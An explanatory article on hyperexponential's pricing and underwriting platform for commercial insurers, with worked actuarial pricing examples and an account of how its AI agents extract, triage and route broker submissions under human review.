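# Hyperexponential's AI underwriting and pricing platform for commercial insurers

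## What do commercial insurers need pricing software for?

Hyperexponential, usually called hx, is a London company founded in 2017 that sells pricing and underwriting software to commercial insurers. Its first product, hx Renew, lets insurers' mathematicians write pricing models in the programming language Python. The company has since built a wider platform around hx Renew, in which AI agents prepare cases for people to decide. Guidewire, a larger maker of insurance software, agreed to buy hx in October 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Guidewire to Buy UK Insurance AI Firm hyperexponential* (2026).

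### Who does what in commercial underwriting

Commercial insurance covers organisations. It might insure a bakery's ovens, or a builder's liability if falling scaffolding injures a passer-by. Specialty insurance is the part of the industry that covers unusual or very large risks, such as ships, aircraft and cyber attacks.

A company that wants this kind of cover usually hires a broker, who describes the business to several insurers and asks each for a quote. The package the broker sends is called a submission. hyperexponential's *Underwriting workbench guide* lists the forms submissions take, including emails, PDFs, spreadsheets and loss runs (lists of a customer's past claims). For a factory, the package might contain a covering email, a schedule of buildings with their values, an engineer's report on fire protection and five years of loss runs, each in its author's own layout.

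An underwriter at the insurer reviews the submission and decides whether to accept the risk, at what price and on what terms. The insurer's guidelines set out its appetite, meaning the kinds of risk it wants to write, and each underwriter has an authority, a limit up to which they may decide alone. A case above that limit goes to someone more senior as a referral. Much of this work does not lead to a policy, since by hyperexponential's account many commercial and specialty insurers insure only a small share of the submissions they receive.

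Actuaries study claims across the insurer's whole book of policies and build raters, the models or spreadsheets that calculate a price from facts about a risk. The insurer is often insured in turn by a reinsurer, which wants its own view of whether the original prices were high enough. Insurers also delegate some underwriting to outside firms called managing general agents (MGAs), which select and price risks on their behalf. The insurers still pay the claims, so they want evidence that the MGA is pricing as it promised, and the MGA needs good records of how it reached each price.

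### Why a factory is harder to price than a family car

Unlike most manufacturers, an insurer doesn't know what its product will cost before selling it. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for trainee actuaries, explains that the cost of a policy depends on the claims that follow. For family cars, insurers can estimate this cost because they have data on so many cars. The textbook's round figures can be applied to cars as an example. If two million cars produce 100,000 claims in a year, costing $300 million, the claim frequency is 5%, the average claim costs $3,000, and the average car costs the insurer $150. An actuary can split such data by the driver's age, the district and the model of car and still have plenty of cases in most of the groups.

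An insurer can use data like these to write a manual that gives each customer a fixed price. Commercial insurance leaves more to judgement. *Commercial Lines Price Monitoring*, Vaughn's 2004 paper on American practice, describes commercial rating plans with fewer rating factors and several ways to adjust the result by hand. One of these is schedule rating, in which an underwriter might move the price by 10% for the quality of the customer's management. US states often allowed total adjustments of up to 40% in either direction. Regulators let the underwriter choose the rate for some classes whose members differ too widely, or which have too little data, to support a manual rate.

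Commercial risks are hard to price from past claims. An insurer may cover only a few hundred similar factories, and even those differ in their walls, their machinery and what they store. Serious fires are rare enough that ten years of records may contain none. Ships also move, so the same hull is a different risk on a different route, and its owner may want cover for piracy on one voyage but not on the next. Cyber risks are even harder to price. When Guidewire (2017) announced its purchase of Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk, it described such risks as fast-changing, short of claims history and linked in ways that are not obvious. Car crashes mostly happen one at a time, but a single flaw in a widely used program could produce claims from thousands of policyholders in the same week.

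The broker also negotiates the terms. A customer can agree to pay the first £50,000 of any loss, accept a flood exclusion or ask for a higher limit. Each change alters the expected claims, so the insurer is pricing a contract whose terms are still changing.

### How an insurer builds a price

Werner and Modlin reduce pricing to an equation in which premium equals the sum of claims, the cost of handling them, the insurer's other expenses, and profit. The insurer has to forecast every term in that sum. The premium that satisfies the equation for a particular risk is that risk's technical price.

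Actuaries forecast claims in two main ways. In exposure rating, they start from the size and features of the risk and estimate the claims from what similar risks usually cost. Size means a measure that rises with the likely claims, such as a building's insured value or, for injuries to employees, the payroll. In experience rating, they start from the customer's own claims history.

In an invented example of exposure rating, a manufacturer wants to insure a factory for £20 million. The insurer's rater has a base loss rate of 0.10%, so an average commercial building costs £1 in claims each year for every £1,000 of insured value. The rater applies a factor of 1.20 because this factory's industry has more fires than average, and a factor of 0.90 because the building has sprinklers.

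£20,000,000 × 0.10% × 1.20 × 0.90 = £21,600 of expected claims a year

The insurer wants claims to take up 60% of the premium, which is its target loss ratio, and the other 40% to pay for expenses and profit. Dividing the expected claims by 0.60 gives the technical price:

£21,600 ÷ 0.60 = £36,000

If a rival is bidding, the underwriter might quote £32,400. Rate adequacy is the premium charged divided by the technical price, so this quote is 90% adequate. Expected claims are unchanged, so they now take up about 67% of the premium. The table shows the combined ratio, which is claims plus expenses as a share of premium, assuming expenses of £10,800 at either price. An insurer loses money on its underwriting when this ratio is above 100%.

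| | At the technical price | At the quote |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | £36,000 | £32,400 |
| Expected claims | £21,600 | £21,600 |
| Expected loss ratio | 60% | 67% |
| Expenses | £10,800 | £10,800 |
| Combined ratio | 90% | 100% |
| Expected underwriting profit | £3,600 | nil |

The 10% discount has removed all the expected profit. In practice the insurer would probably keep a little profit, because brokers' commission is usually a percentage of the premium and would fall with the price.

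Experience rating can then correct the forecast. The Casualty Actuarial Society (2021), a professional body for actuaries, sets two conditions for adjusting a group's rate to fit one customer: the group must be mixed, and the customer must be large enough for its own record to carry some weight. Actuaries call that weight credibility. Werner and Modlin give the formula, in which Z is a number between 0 and 1:

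estimate = Z × the customer's own experience + (1 − Z) × related experience

A haulier with 500 lorries has accidents every month, so an actuary should give its record a high Z. The Z for a single factory should be low, because ten years without a claim may only mean that the fire hasn't happened yet. Suppose the factory's past claims, adjusted for inflation, average £30,000 a year, and the actuary sets Z at 0.2. The estimate becomes 0.2 × £30,000 + 0.8 × £21,600, or £23,280, and the technical price rises to £38,800. The same £32,400 quote is now only about 84% adequate. The measure of adequacy is therefore only as reliable as the technical price, which depends on choices such as the value of Z.

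### From one quote to a whole book

Actuarial Post distinguishes a policy's technical price, which is based on expected losses, expenses, capital and target returns, from its market price, which competition sets, and treats a gap between them as inevitable. Underwriters quote below the technical price for ordinary commercial reasons. The gap tends to widen in a softening market, when prices are falling, and the damage takes time to appear because claims can emerge years after the insurer grants the discount. An insurer therefore wants to know how adequate its prices are across thousands of policies while it can still change them. Slides on price monitoring published by the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the British professional body, include the comparison of actual prices with benchmarks among the things an insurer must be able to measure.

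An insurer's official rates can misstate how much its prices have changed, because underwriters also give discounts. Vaughn imagines an insurer that wins approval to raise its standard rates for commercial vehicles by 10%. Its underwriters had been giving an average discount of 10%, and competition now pushes them to give 15%. The real increase is only 3.9% (1.10 × 0.85 ÷ 0.90 = 1.039), so the official rates alone would overstate it by more than six percentage points.

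Changes in cover also make price increases harder to measure. Lloyd's of London, the market where many specialty insurers trade, gave its underwriters an example in *PMDR* (2011). A shipowner adds a second vessel and piracy cover at renewal. The enlarged cover would have cost £2.2 million at the old price level, and the insurer charges £2.42 million, a like-for-like increase of 10%. Most of the rise in the shipowner's bill comes from the added cover. To calculate the like-for-like change for every renewal, an insurer needs last year's terms, this year's terms and a rater that can price both.

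### Spreadsheets, retyping and the wait for IT

Much of this arithmetic happens in Excel. The venture capital firm a16z, an investor in hx, says actuaries and underwriters still price risk using cumbersome Excel models and legacy software. An investor has a reason to make the older tools look bad, but the observation is not controversial. Kistnassamy and Jaitak's *Pricing at an inflection point*, a 2025 briefing from the actuarial consultancy Hymans Robertson, lists Excel among the normal options for a pricing platform. It cites familiarity as an advantage of Excel, and limited audit trails and poor scalability as disadvantages.

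An actuary could build the factory rater above in an afternoon without a programmer, and an underwriter could open it and follow every step. But if each underwriter saves a separate file for each customer, corrections to the master version won't reach those files, and next year's renewal may start from last year's file with last year's factors still in it. People tend to notice large mistakes, such as a missing zero in the insured value that would price the factory at £3,600. A sprinkler discount left in the file after the sprinklers have failed an inspection is harder to spot, because it lowers the technical price from £40,000 to £36,000, which still looks reasonable.

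Different raters can also use different definitions of the technical price, which hyperexponential warns often happens where underwriters have built some pricing tools and actuaries others. If one team's figure includes the broker's commission and another's leaves it out, 90% adequacy means something different for each team, and an average of the two has little meaning.

*Impacts Across the Firm* (Duncan, Madigan and Walsh, 2021), a presentation to a seminar for actuaries, described underwriters who spend more time gathering data than analysing it, switch between workstations and retype the same facts into several systems. Slow referrals also lose insurers business, because brokers go to whichever insurer answers first. The presentation was partly a pitch, since Duncan worked for a seller of pricing software, but the problems it described closely match those in hx's material.

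Insurers that move their raters out of Excel and into a central system can run into a different delay. Hyperexponential describes a process in which actuaries build or update a model, the IT department implements it, and underwriters receive the change later. Even simple updates can take months. This is a vendor's account with no survey behind it, but any such delay can lead to underpricing. Suppose higher repair costs push the factory's base loss rate from 0.10% to 0.11%, which raises the correct technical price to £39,600. Until the new rate goes live, an underwriter who charges £36,000 will see the quote listed as 100% adequate, when it is actually 91% adequate.

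Duncan and colleagues describe two cases in which slow information did harm. In the first, a disguised case, two insurers saw sales climb in the same segment. One had poorly connected data and decided to expand. The other could see claims rising alongside sales, so it stopped writing new business while it investigated, then left the segment. Customers there had begun to offer a new service with a much higher potential for loss. The second case is American commercial motor insurance, where the industry's loss ratio rose from 66% in 2007 to 76% in 2016. Insurers ran their pricing and reserving models only one to four times a year, which delayed their response. But the models also lacked data on miles driven and on drivers distracted by their phones, and releasing raters faster would not have supplied either.

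Estimates of what poor pricing costs come mainly from firms with a commercial interest. a16z reports that unnamed insurers put the cost at more than 6% of premiums. It applies that percentage to a $7 trillion global industry, far larger than the commercial lines hx serves. Kistnassamy and Jaitak suggest that better pricing can improve the combined ratio by three to five percentage points, but give no data. Their account of regulation is more reliable. They expect Lloyd's and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British insurers, to look for controlled, versioned pricing models and a record of when and why underwriters depart from the technical price. Both are hard to produce when pricing is kept in a folder of spreadsheets.

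### Rater, workbench and policy administration system

Three kinds of software share this work, though vendors do not always divide the functions among them in the same way. The rater calculates the price. An underwriting workbench gathers submissions, outside data, pricing and approvals in one place, so an underwriter can take a case from the broker's email to a decision. The policy administration system, Guidewire's main business, issues the policy, accounts for the premium and records later changes to the cover.

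For the invented factory, the workbench would open a case when the broker's email arrived and collect the building values and the engineer's report. The rater would use those facts to calculate a price of £36,000. If the underwriter reduced it to £32,400, the workbench would record the discount and send it to a senior colleague if it exceeded the underwriter's authority. Once the broker accepted, the policy administration system would issue the contract and bill the customer.

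Hyperexponential says older workbenches moved cases between people while a separate rater produced the technical price, so someone had to transfer the numbers by hand. The company now sells a workbench with a built-in rater, so its guide naturally favours that design. An insurer can also connect separate products, provided that the facts about a risk pass between them without anyone retyping them.

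## How does Hyperexponential's pricing engine work?

The rater in hx's workbench is older than the workbench itself, and hx first sold it as a separate product, hx Renew. In July 2025, the company's chief product officer still described hx Renew as its core pricing engine, according to Insurance Times' *’[This] is a massive new product area for us’* (2025). hx's website also uses two other names. Hyperexponential's *Underwriting & Decisioning Platform* uses "Decision Engine" for the place where an insurer keeps its models and rules, and hyperexponential's *Calculation Engines* uses "Calculation Engines".

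hx does not explain how these names relate, but the functions overlap heavily. Under both the old name and the newest one, actuaries write raters in Python, keep every version and release them to underwriters. The Calculation Engines also cover rules on appetite, referral and eligibility, and AI agents can run them as well as people. Even the rules are not entirely new, since hyperexponential's *The pricing and underwriting platform for complex risk* already offered hx Renew customers a way to build guidelines and authority limits into their pricing tools. The likeliest reading is that Calculation Engines are hx Renew's pricing models with a wider job and a new name.

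### Writing a model

Hyperexponential's *Partner Pathway*, a guide to the company's training courses, lists what trainees have to build: a data schema, parameter files, a rating algorithm and a view. For the factory in the previous section, the data schema would define the inputs (insured value, industry, sprinklers) and the outputs (expected claims, technical price). The parameter files would hold the numbers that actuaries revise from time to time, such as the industry factor of 1.20. The algorithm turns the inputs and parameters into a price. The view is the underwriter's screen, which customers can build with React, a common toolkit for web pages.

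In plain Python, without any of hx's own libraries, the factory's algorithm could be this short:

```python
def technical_price(insured_value, industry, has_sprinklers, p):
    claims = insured_value * p["base_rate"] * p["industry_factor"][industry]
    if has_sprinklers:
        claims = claims * p["sprinkler_factor"]
    return claims / p["target_loss_ratio"]
```

Here `p` stands for the parameters, and the function returns £36,000 for the factory. Because the factors are kept outside the formula, an actuary can raise the industry factor to 1.35 by editing one number, which is all a colleague reviewing the change has to check.

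Real raters are much longer. A customer may own thousands of buildings, or buy cover in layers, where one insurer pays the first £5 million of a loss and another pays the next £10 million. Hyperexponential's *Elevating the craft of underwriting* advertises support for data frames. These are tables in which a program can do the same calculation for every row at once, so they suit a long list of buildings.

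Actuaries can also reuse code. Hyperexponential's *hx Renew for actuaries* describes ready-made templates for specialty insurance, as well as components that a team can share between models. The credibility formula from the previous section would be a good one to share, so that every rater weights a customer's own claims in the same way. hx's claim that customers build models ten times faster rests partly on this reuse. However, an error in a shared component misprices every line of business that uses it.

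As actuaries build a model, hx Renew creates a database to store underwriters' inputs and the model's results. Stuart Quinlan, an executive at the reinsurer Conduit Re, says in the same article that his company groups its stored pricing data by line of business to set development factors, the multipliers that estimate how much recent claims will still grow. With separate spreadsheets, someone would have to open every file and copy out the numbers before doing this.

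### Bringing in an Excel rater

Most insurers already have raters in Excel. Hyperexponential sells a converter that instantly turns a spreadsheet into Python code with parameter tables, according to the company's *Build your competitive edge*. An AI agent then helps build the screen that underwriters use.

A workbook mixes data, parameters and formulas, which the platform keeps separate. In an Excel version of the factory rater, the insured value, the 1.20 and the formula might sit in neighbouring cells. The converter has to put the insured value in the data schema, the 1.20 in a parameter table and the formula in the algorithm. The parts the workbook's author added by hand are awkward to convert, such as a hidden sheet, a macro or a number typed over a formula for one customer. hx does not publish figures on how often the converter gets these right, so "instantly" probably describes the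 first draft better than the finished rater.

Hyperexponential's *hx for actuaries* also offers a slower check, the parallel run. The team enters the same risks into the old workbook and the new Python model and compares the prices. If the workbook gives £36,000 for the factory and the new model gives £40,000, the new model has left out the sprinkler discount. Matching prices show only that the new model reproduces the workbook, including any mistakes in it, such as counting the broker's commission twice.

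hx says most implementations for actuarial teams take four to eight weeks, including help with moving models and training staff. Moving old raters has been part of its business from early on. Lloyd's, in *Hyperexponential (hx)*, reports that hx used a 2019 accelerator programme there to show that it could bring existing models into Renew from older systems.

### Rules that work like prices

An insurer can write many of its other underwriting rules as code too. Suppose it will not insure any factory worth more than £50 million, has no appetite for factories that store lithium batteries, and wants a senior underwriter to approve any quote below 85% of the technical price. The last of these rules needs one line:

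```python
refer = premium / technical_price < 0.85
```

At the old industry factor, the £32,400 quote is 90% of the technical price, so the underwriter can issue it alone. If an actuary raises the factor to 1.35, the technical price rises to £40,500 and the same quote is only 80% of it. The quote now needs a referral, even though the referral rule is unchanged.

hx gives this kind of consistency as the main reason to keep prices and rules together. An insurer that sorts incoming submissions by one set of rules and prices them by another can spend its underwriters' time on cases that the pricing model will later show to be unattractive. In hyperexponential's *Underwriting Governance*, the company says that its sorting of submissions runs on the same models as its pricing, and that changes to the rules take effect immediately. Staff can make standard changes through menus and keep Python for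 the complicated ones.

The same link can overload senior underwriters. If hundreds of current quotes are between 85% and 90% of the technical price, one new factor could send all of them to a few senior underwriters on the same morning. An insurer would want to check for this before releasing the change.

### Testing and release

hx tells its customers to test a model on expected cases, edge cases and exceptions. For the factory rater, an expected case is the £20 million building with sprinklers, which should come out at £36,000. An edge case is a quote at exactly 85% of the technical price, which the rule above would let through. An exception is a factory whose industry is missing from the table. If the programmer had told the model to use a factor of 1.00 whenever it found no match, the factory would cost £30,000. That looks like a reasonable price, so an underwriter might not notice the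 error. It would be safer for the model to stop and ask for the industry.

Regression tests run old cases through a changed model to find unintended differences. If the actuary has altered one industry's factor and the price of an office block also moves, something else in the model has changed. hx says that these tests run before any update goes live. They can catch coding errors, but to judge whether 1.35 is the right factor, the insurer needs claims data and a second actuary to challenge the choice.

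Once an authorized person has approved the new version, the actuary can release it. hx keeps the test and live environments side by side, and says that moving a model from one to the other takes a couple of clicks. It attributes the time saving to actuaries releasing models themselves, without relying on IT teams or outside vendors. IT staff must still manage logins and connect the platform to the insurer's other systems, and hx itself refers to "appropriate IT oversight".

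George Murphy, a pricing manager at the insurer Antares, says in hx's article for actuaries that changes used to take two to four weeks and now take less than a week. This is one customer's account, and hx chose to quote it, but his estimate is still more useful than the couple of clicks because it presumably includes time spent on testing and approval.

### What the platform records

The table shows what happens to the factory from the model change to the final quote. The middle column combines hx's descriptions of its version history, approvals and audit trail.

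| Step | What hx says the platform keeps | The factory |
|---|---|---|
| Model change | The new version and its parameters; who made the change, when and why | An actuary raises the industry factor to 1.35 after a run of fires |
| Testing | The test results | The standard factory comes out at £40,500 and offices do not move |
| Approval | The decision to release the version | The head of pricing agrees |
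| Quote | Each revision, with its assumptions and reasons | The underwriter offers £32,400 to beat a rival |
| Referral | Who decided, what they saw, and which models and rules applied | A senior underwriter accepts a price 20% below the technical price |

hx mostly uses "peer review" for checks on quotes, in which a second underwriter looks at a colleague's work, and "approval" for checks on models. Software can note the time and the user's name without any help. The reason for a decision is only as good as what the person typed, and an auditor will learn little from a year of discounts that all carry the note "market conditions".

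These records are more useful because the engine is deterministic, as Wilson describes it in *Meet hyperoperator*. The same version of a deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. hx's engines can do this because they run ordinary code, while a language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. If a regulator asks in three years why the factory's technical price was £36,000, the insurer can load the old version, enter the old facts and get £36,000 again. If the engine were not deterministic, the rerun might give £35,200, and nobody could tell whether someone had altered the file or the model had varied. Regression tests would also be much harder to interpret, because prices could change even when the code and inputs had not.

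Keeping a model deterministic takes some care. Many raters for large risks use simulation, which hx teaches in one of its Python courses. Simulations draw random numbers, so the insurer has to store the starting point of the random sequence to get the same answer later. A rater may also look up a flood score from an outside supplier, who may later revise it, so the insurer needs to keep the score it used. hx does not publish how its platform handles either case. A deterministic model can still give the wrong price.

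The insurer must also decide which version to use to price a given case. According to Hyperexponential's *Insurance Rating & Calculation Engine*, underwriters, systems and agents always get the current approved release. But Send, whose underwriting workbench connects to hx, describes two options in its technical notes, *HyperExponential (Hx) Integration*. Its customers can use the version that was live on the date the cover starts, or stay with the version that produced the first quote.

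Suppose the underwriter quotes for the factory on Monday, the insurer releases the new factor on Wednesday, and the broker asks on Friday what a higher limit would cost. If the insurer keeps using the version from the first quote, the customer avoids a sudden price increase, but the insurer sells cover at a rate it no longer thinks is right. By default, Send blocks draft models but doesn't require all the options for one customer to use the same version, so a broker could be comparing prices from two different models.

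### Re-pricing the whole book

Before releasing the new factor, the insurer should check how it affects other policies. Batch rating runs a group of stored policies through the changed model and compares the new results with the old. Hyperexponential's *Introducing Batch Rating* lists technical price, rate adequacy and expected loss ratio among the measures that batch rating reports.

The table shows an invented book of four policies. All use the base loss rate of 0.10% and the target loss ratio of 60%. Only the two factories are in the industry whose factor rises from 1.20 to 1.35.

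| Policy | Premium charged | Old technical price | New technical price | Old adequacy | New adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The factory | £32,400 | £36,000 | £40,500 | 90% | 80% |
| Smaller factory, no sprinklers | £24,000 | £24,000 | £27,000 | 100% | 89% |
| Office block, with sprinklers | £28,350 | £27,000 | £27,000 | 105% | 105% |
| Warehouse, no sprinklers | £23,750 | £25,000 | £25,000 | 95% | 95% |
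| Whole book | £108,500 | £112,000 | £119,500 | 97% | 91% |

The expected loss ratio across the book rises from 62% to 66%, so the book now looks less profitable. The insurer has only changed its estimate; the buildings' fire risk is the same, and no money has been paid or received.

The technical price of the whole book rises by 6.7%, but factories rise by 12.5% and the other two buildings don't change. Actuaries call these uneven movements dislocation, and dislocation analysis shows which customers' prices move and by how much. The factory will be the hardest policy to renew. To charge the full new technical price, the insurer would have to remove last year's discount as well, raising the premium by 25%, from £32,400 to £40,500. The insurer might spread the rise over two years or accept losing the account.

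Actuaries often change several things at once. Suppose the team also lowers the sprinkler factor from 0.90 to 0.85, because sprinklers limit damage more than it had assumed. Together the two changes add only £3,750 to the book's technical price. Hyperexponential's *Price with precision* describes a way to chain batch runs so that each one isolates a single change. If the team ran the industry change first, it would add £7,500 and the sprinkler change would then take off £3,750. If the team ran the sprinkler change first, it would take off £3,500 and the industry change would then add £7,250, because the factors multiply each other. The total is the same, but anyone comparing such breakdowns needs to know the order of the steps.

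hx reports that one customer re-priced 1,000 policies in under a minute, a job that had taken more than two and a half hours. It does not describe the customer's model or its old method, so the comparison may not hold for other insurers. If the tool is anywhere near that fast, an actuary could try factors of 1.30, 1.35 and 1.40 in one sitting instead of choosing one in advance. Batch rating began in 2025 as a trial for invited customers and was the first part of Portfolio Intelligence, hx's tools for examining a whole book. hyperexponential has since listed both batch rating and dislocation analysis among its features for actuaries.

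Old policies do not always contain the data a new model needs. If the new rater requires wall cladding data and last year's did not, someone has to find or assume the cladding type for every building in the book. Send warns of a similar problem at renewal, when hx normally copies last year's data into the new case, and says customers should turn copying off if the model's structure has changed too much. Batch rating, as hx describes it, compares prices for the insurer's existing customers but does not predict which of them will leave at renewal.

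### What outsiders can see of the architecture

Send's notes describe how a case moves between hx and another company's workbench. When the underwriter asks for a quote, the workbench creates a policy record in hx and specifies the model version. hx collects the facts about the risk, and the underwriter prices it on hx's screen. hx then sends the technical price and the premium charged back to the workbench, so nobody has to retype them. Once the underwriter completes the quote, hx marks its record as final.

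However, the connection does not check the customer's calculations. A policy can have several layers, each with sections for different kinds of cover, such as damage to the building and lost income while it is closed. Send warns that if an hx model adds up the sections incorrectly, the workbench will store premiums that do not match.

According to a hyperexponential job advertisement, customers develop models in Python and React, while engineers on the company's shared systems write in Rust and Kotlin, two languages often used for large services. The company also asks for experience with Amazon's cloud. Another advertisement, *Senior Software Engineer (Data Experience)*, is for an engineer to design data systems for portfolio analysis "from the ground up", which suggests that this part of the platform is much less mature than the pricing engine.

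hx reserves its hands-on courses in building and publishing models for customers and partners. It does not publish a full developer manual, an account of how it keeps one customer's code apart from another's, or independent measurements of speed. Outsiders therefore have to take its word on how reliably the engine reproduces old prices and how thoroughly the automatic tests cover a model. Customers are better placed to check, because hx promises them access to their own data, configuration and code at any time.

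## How does a broker's submission move through the platform?

The factory rater needs the insured value, the industry and whether the building has sprinklers. The broker sends these facts scattered across an email and several attachments. McKinsey's *The future underwriting operating system* reports that underwriters at many insurers still read the emails, pick out the facts, chase missing information and move each case along by hand, which takes days or sometimes weeks.

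hx sells two products for this work. Triage, announced in September 2025, reads submissions and ranks them. Workflow Builder, which came a year later, sets the stages each case goes through and the points at which a person must step in. Camps (2026), in *hx Live London 2026*, presents reading, triage, outside data and pricing as things underwriters can already do in hx. hyperoperator, the agent meant to carry a case through all of them, was still in a controlled rollout.

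### From email to data

The software first gathers the broker's email and its attachments into one case. It then extracts the facts, identifies the type of document each came from, and matches the facts to the insurer's fields, as hyperexponential's *What is AI Submission Ingestion for Insurance?* explains. Older systems needed documents in a predictable layout, but language models have made that less important. The same article cites a Sollers survey in which 20% of commercial insurers already used AI to sort submissions and extract data, so hx is not alone in offering this.

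hx's Ingestion Agent matches fields in two ways, according to hyperexponential's *Don't just ingest data, let it create profit for you*. If a column is headed "industry" and the pricing model has a field called "industry", the agent matches the names. Otherwise it goes by meaning, so "wet-pipe system throughout" in the engineer's report should become a yes for sprinklers. Matching by meaning is more useful but also riskier. On a British property policy, the "declared value" and the "sum insured" can be different amounts, because the second may include an allowance for inflation.

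The insurer sets the fields by writing its pricing model. hx says that if actuaries later add a field for wall cladding, the agent detects the new field and adjusts the matching automatically.

The insurer also chooses which checks to run on the extracted data. Suppose the schedule lists a main hall at £12 million, a warehouse at £5 million and, on a second page, an office at £3 million. If the agent misses the second page, the insured value will be £17 million and the technical price £30,600 instead of £36,000. A quote of £32,400 would then look 106% adequate. A check that compares the total with the £20 million in the broker's email would catch the mistake.

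The agent also produces a confidence score. hx advises insurers to send doubtful values, before they reach pricing, to the underwriter who will make the next decision. It also advises them to concentrate on the fields that could change the price or the decision. A wrong phone number for the broker does little harm. The underwriter should be able to see where each value came from, its confidence score and whether anyone has checked it. These steps don't help when the broker typed a figure wrongly and the agent read it correctly.

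### Clearance and appetite

Clearance checks whether the insurer already has the risk. Two brokers may be competing for the same manufacturer's business, or another office of the insurer may already cover the factory. Without clearance, two underwriters could offer different prices for the same factory.

Wilson lists clearance among the steps hyperoperator can run, but does not explain how the platform recognises a match. Company names make matching difficult. For example, "Harlow Castings Ltd" and "Harlow Group", at the same address, might be one customer or two. The insurer has to decide how close a match must be before a person looks at it, and which broker to deal with if two send the same risk.

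The platform then compares the case with the insurer's appetite. The previous section's rules exclude factories worth more than £50 million and factories that store lithium batteries. This factory passes the first rule, but the broker's documents don't mention batteries. The insurer must decide in advance whether the platform should assume there are none, decline the case or ask the broker. Assuming there are none is fastest, but could let in factories the rule was meant to exclude.

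Hyperexponential's *Underwriting Automation & Operations Platform* includes automatic declines among the outcomes it counts, so a broker can be refused at this stage, before an underwriter has opened the file. A quick refusal lets the broker try elsewhere sooner, but the platform could turn away a good customer if it misreads an attachment.

An insurer can also test a change in appetite before adopting it. hyperexponential's *Grow premium, not headcount* advertises scenario analysis that estimates how a change would affect the number, mix and profitability of cases. For instance, if the insurer raised its limit from £50 million to £60 million, it could estimate how many more factories would reach its underwriters. The estimate would be less reliable for kinds of risk that brokers have stopped sending because the insurer always refused them.

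### Which submission comes first?

Hyperexponential (2025) said at the launch that triage ranks submissions by how well they fit the insurer's appetite, instead of by order of arrival. The insurer writes the ranking rules, which can also include profitability. In a November 2026 post listed in *The latest from hx*, the company urges insurers to sort the queue "on economics, not on odds".

A hypothetical queue shows how much the choice of rule matters. Expected profit, in the last column, is the profit on a sale multiplied by the chance of making it.

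| Submission | Arrived | Profit if sold | Chance of a sale | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 08:10 | £400 | 60% | £240 |
| Office block | 08:40 | £2,700 | 20% | £540 |
| The factory | 09:05 | £3,600 | 30% | £1,080 |

The factory ranks last by arrival time, second by chance of a sale and first by expected profit. The insurer can rank cases by expected profit only if it has at least a rough price for each one.

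A queue sorted only by expected profit would leave the bakery at the bottom every day. The bakery's broker may also handle factories, and may stop sending their submissions to an insurer that never answers about small shops. The insurer might therefore move a case up as its deadline approaches, or send small cases through a separate process that needs no underwriter.

The underwriter sees the result on a dashboard, which shows each submission's main features, its triage result and an indicative price.

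### Outside data and the full price

Enrichment adds facts the broker did not supply. Hyperexponential's *Agentic underwriting workbench for Specialty & Commercial Carriers* says insurers can connect outside data suppliers through an API, which lets one program request data from another. For the factory, the insurer might request a flood score for the address and the company's latest accounts. The insurer chooses the suppliers and decides what to do if their data conflict.

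The insurer also has to choose when to request the data. hx's descriptions sometimes put enrichment before the appetite check and sometimes after it, and either order can be right. If a supplier charges for each address, the insurer saves money by rejecting unsuitable cases first. But it can't apply a rule against factories on flood plains until it has the flood score.

The first price is often provisional. If the agent has not yet found out whether there are sprinklers, the rater might leave out the discount and show £40,000. Once the engineer's report confirms the sprinklers, the technical price falls to £36,000. hx says the underwriter can move from the indicative price to full pricing in one click, without re-entering the data. The underwriter can then try a larger excess (the part of each loss that the customer pays) or a different limit.

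### Referral, quote and record

The broker reports that a rival has quoted £30,000. Matching it would mean charging 83% of the technical price, which is below the insurer's 85% threshold, so the platform sends the case to a senior underwriter. The insurer can base such referrals on the risk's features, its own appetite, authority limits or a model's result.

According to hyperexponential's *Underwriting Workbench*, the senior underwriter sees the facts about the factory, the pricing result, the reason for the referral and comparable past decisions. Consulting past decisions can make an insurer more consistent, but it can also spread bad habits. If colleagues approved 20% discounts on the last five factories, a sixth discount will look normal. In this case, the senior underwriter refuses £30,000 but allows £32,400, and the underwriter sends the quote.

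The platform adds the underwriters' notes and attachments to its audit trail. Triage keeps data on every submission, including those that never become policies, so an insurer can also learn from the cases it lost. It compares the number of submissions received with the number quoted and sold for each broker and type of business. If a broker sends 200 submissions and the insurer quotes for 100 of them but sells only four policies, the insurer is doing a lot of work to win 2% of the broker's submissions. The insurer can't tell from the ratio alone whether its prices are too high, its answers are too slow, or the broker is just collecting quotes to bargain with someone else.

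### Workflow Builder

hx announced Workflow Builder at its New York event in September 2026, although Wilson had already mentioned it in July. Insurers use it to arrange stages such as triage, pricing and approval as reusable blocks. They can build a different path for each line of business, broker, region or level of authority.

hyperexponential's *Workflow Builder* describes three ways to run a stage. In a straight-through stage, the software completes the work and moves the case on. With a human in the loop, the case stops until a person has reviewed it. hx calls the third setting "human-over-the-loop" without defining it. The usual meaning is that work continues while a person watches and can intervene. An insurer might combine the three like this:

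| Stage | Small shops | Factories |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | Straight-through | Person in the loop for doubtful values |
| Clearance | Straight-through | Person in the loop for near matches |
| Appetite | Person overseeing, who samples the declines | Person in the loop for every decline |
| Pricing | Straight-through | Person in the loop |
| Quote | Person overseeing, who can stop a quote | Person in the loop |

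A manager may be too late to correct a bad quote once the broker has accepted it, so the insurer might hold automatic quotes for a short period before sending them. The insurer can also use rules to escalate a case to another setting when the software has low confidence, the policy wording is unusual or the price exceeds someone's authority.

Few large cases move through the stages one after another. The manufacturer may want one policy to cover its buildings, lost income after a fire and liability to injured visitors. Hyperexponential's *Underwriting Workflow Automation* says a workflow can split and merge again, so a property underwriter and a liability underwriter could price their parts at the same time. If the liability part needs a referral, the combined quote has to wait for that referral.

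The workflow can also handle changes after the policy has started. Suppose the manufacturer adds a £5 million building, with sprinklers, halfway through the year. At the same rates, the building's technical price for a full year is £9,000, so the customer would owe about £4,500 for the remaining six months. The building brings the site's total value to £25 million. If the underwriter's authority is limited to £20 million, the workflow should send the change for approval even though the extra premium is small.

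Managers can see where cases slow down, escalate too often or repeatedly need the same correction. If most factory submissions stop because the agent's answer about sprinklers has a low confidence score, the insurer could ask brokers to state on a form whether the building has them. It could also lower the score below which a person has to check. Both changes would shorten the queue, but the second would let more wrong values through.

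### Seeing the whole book while pricing one risk

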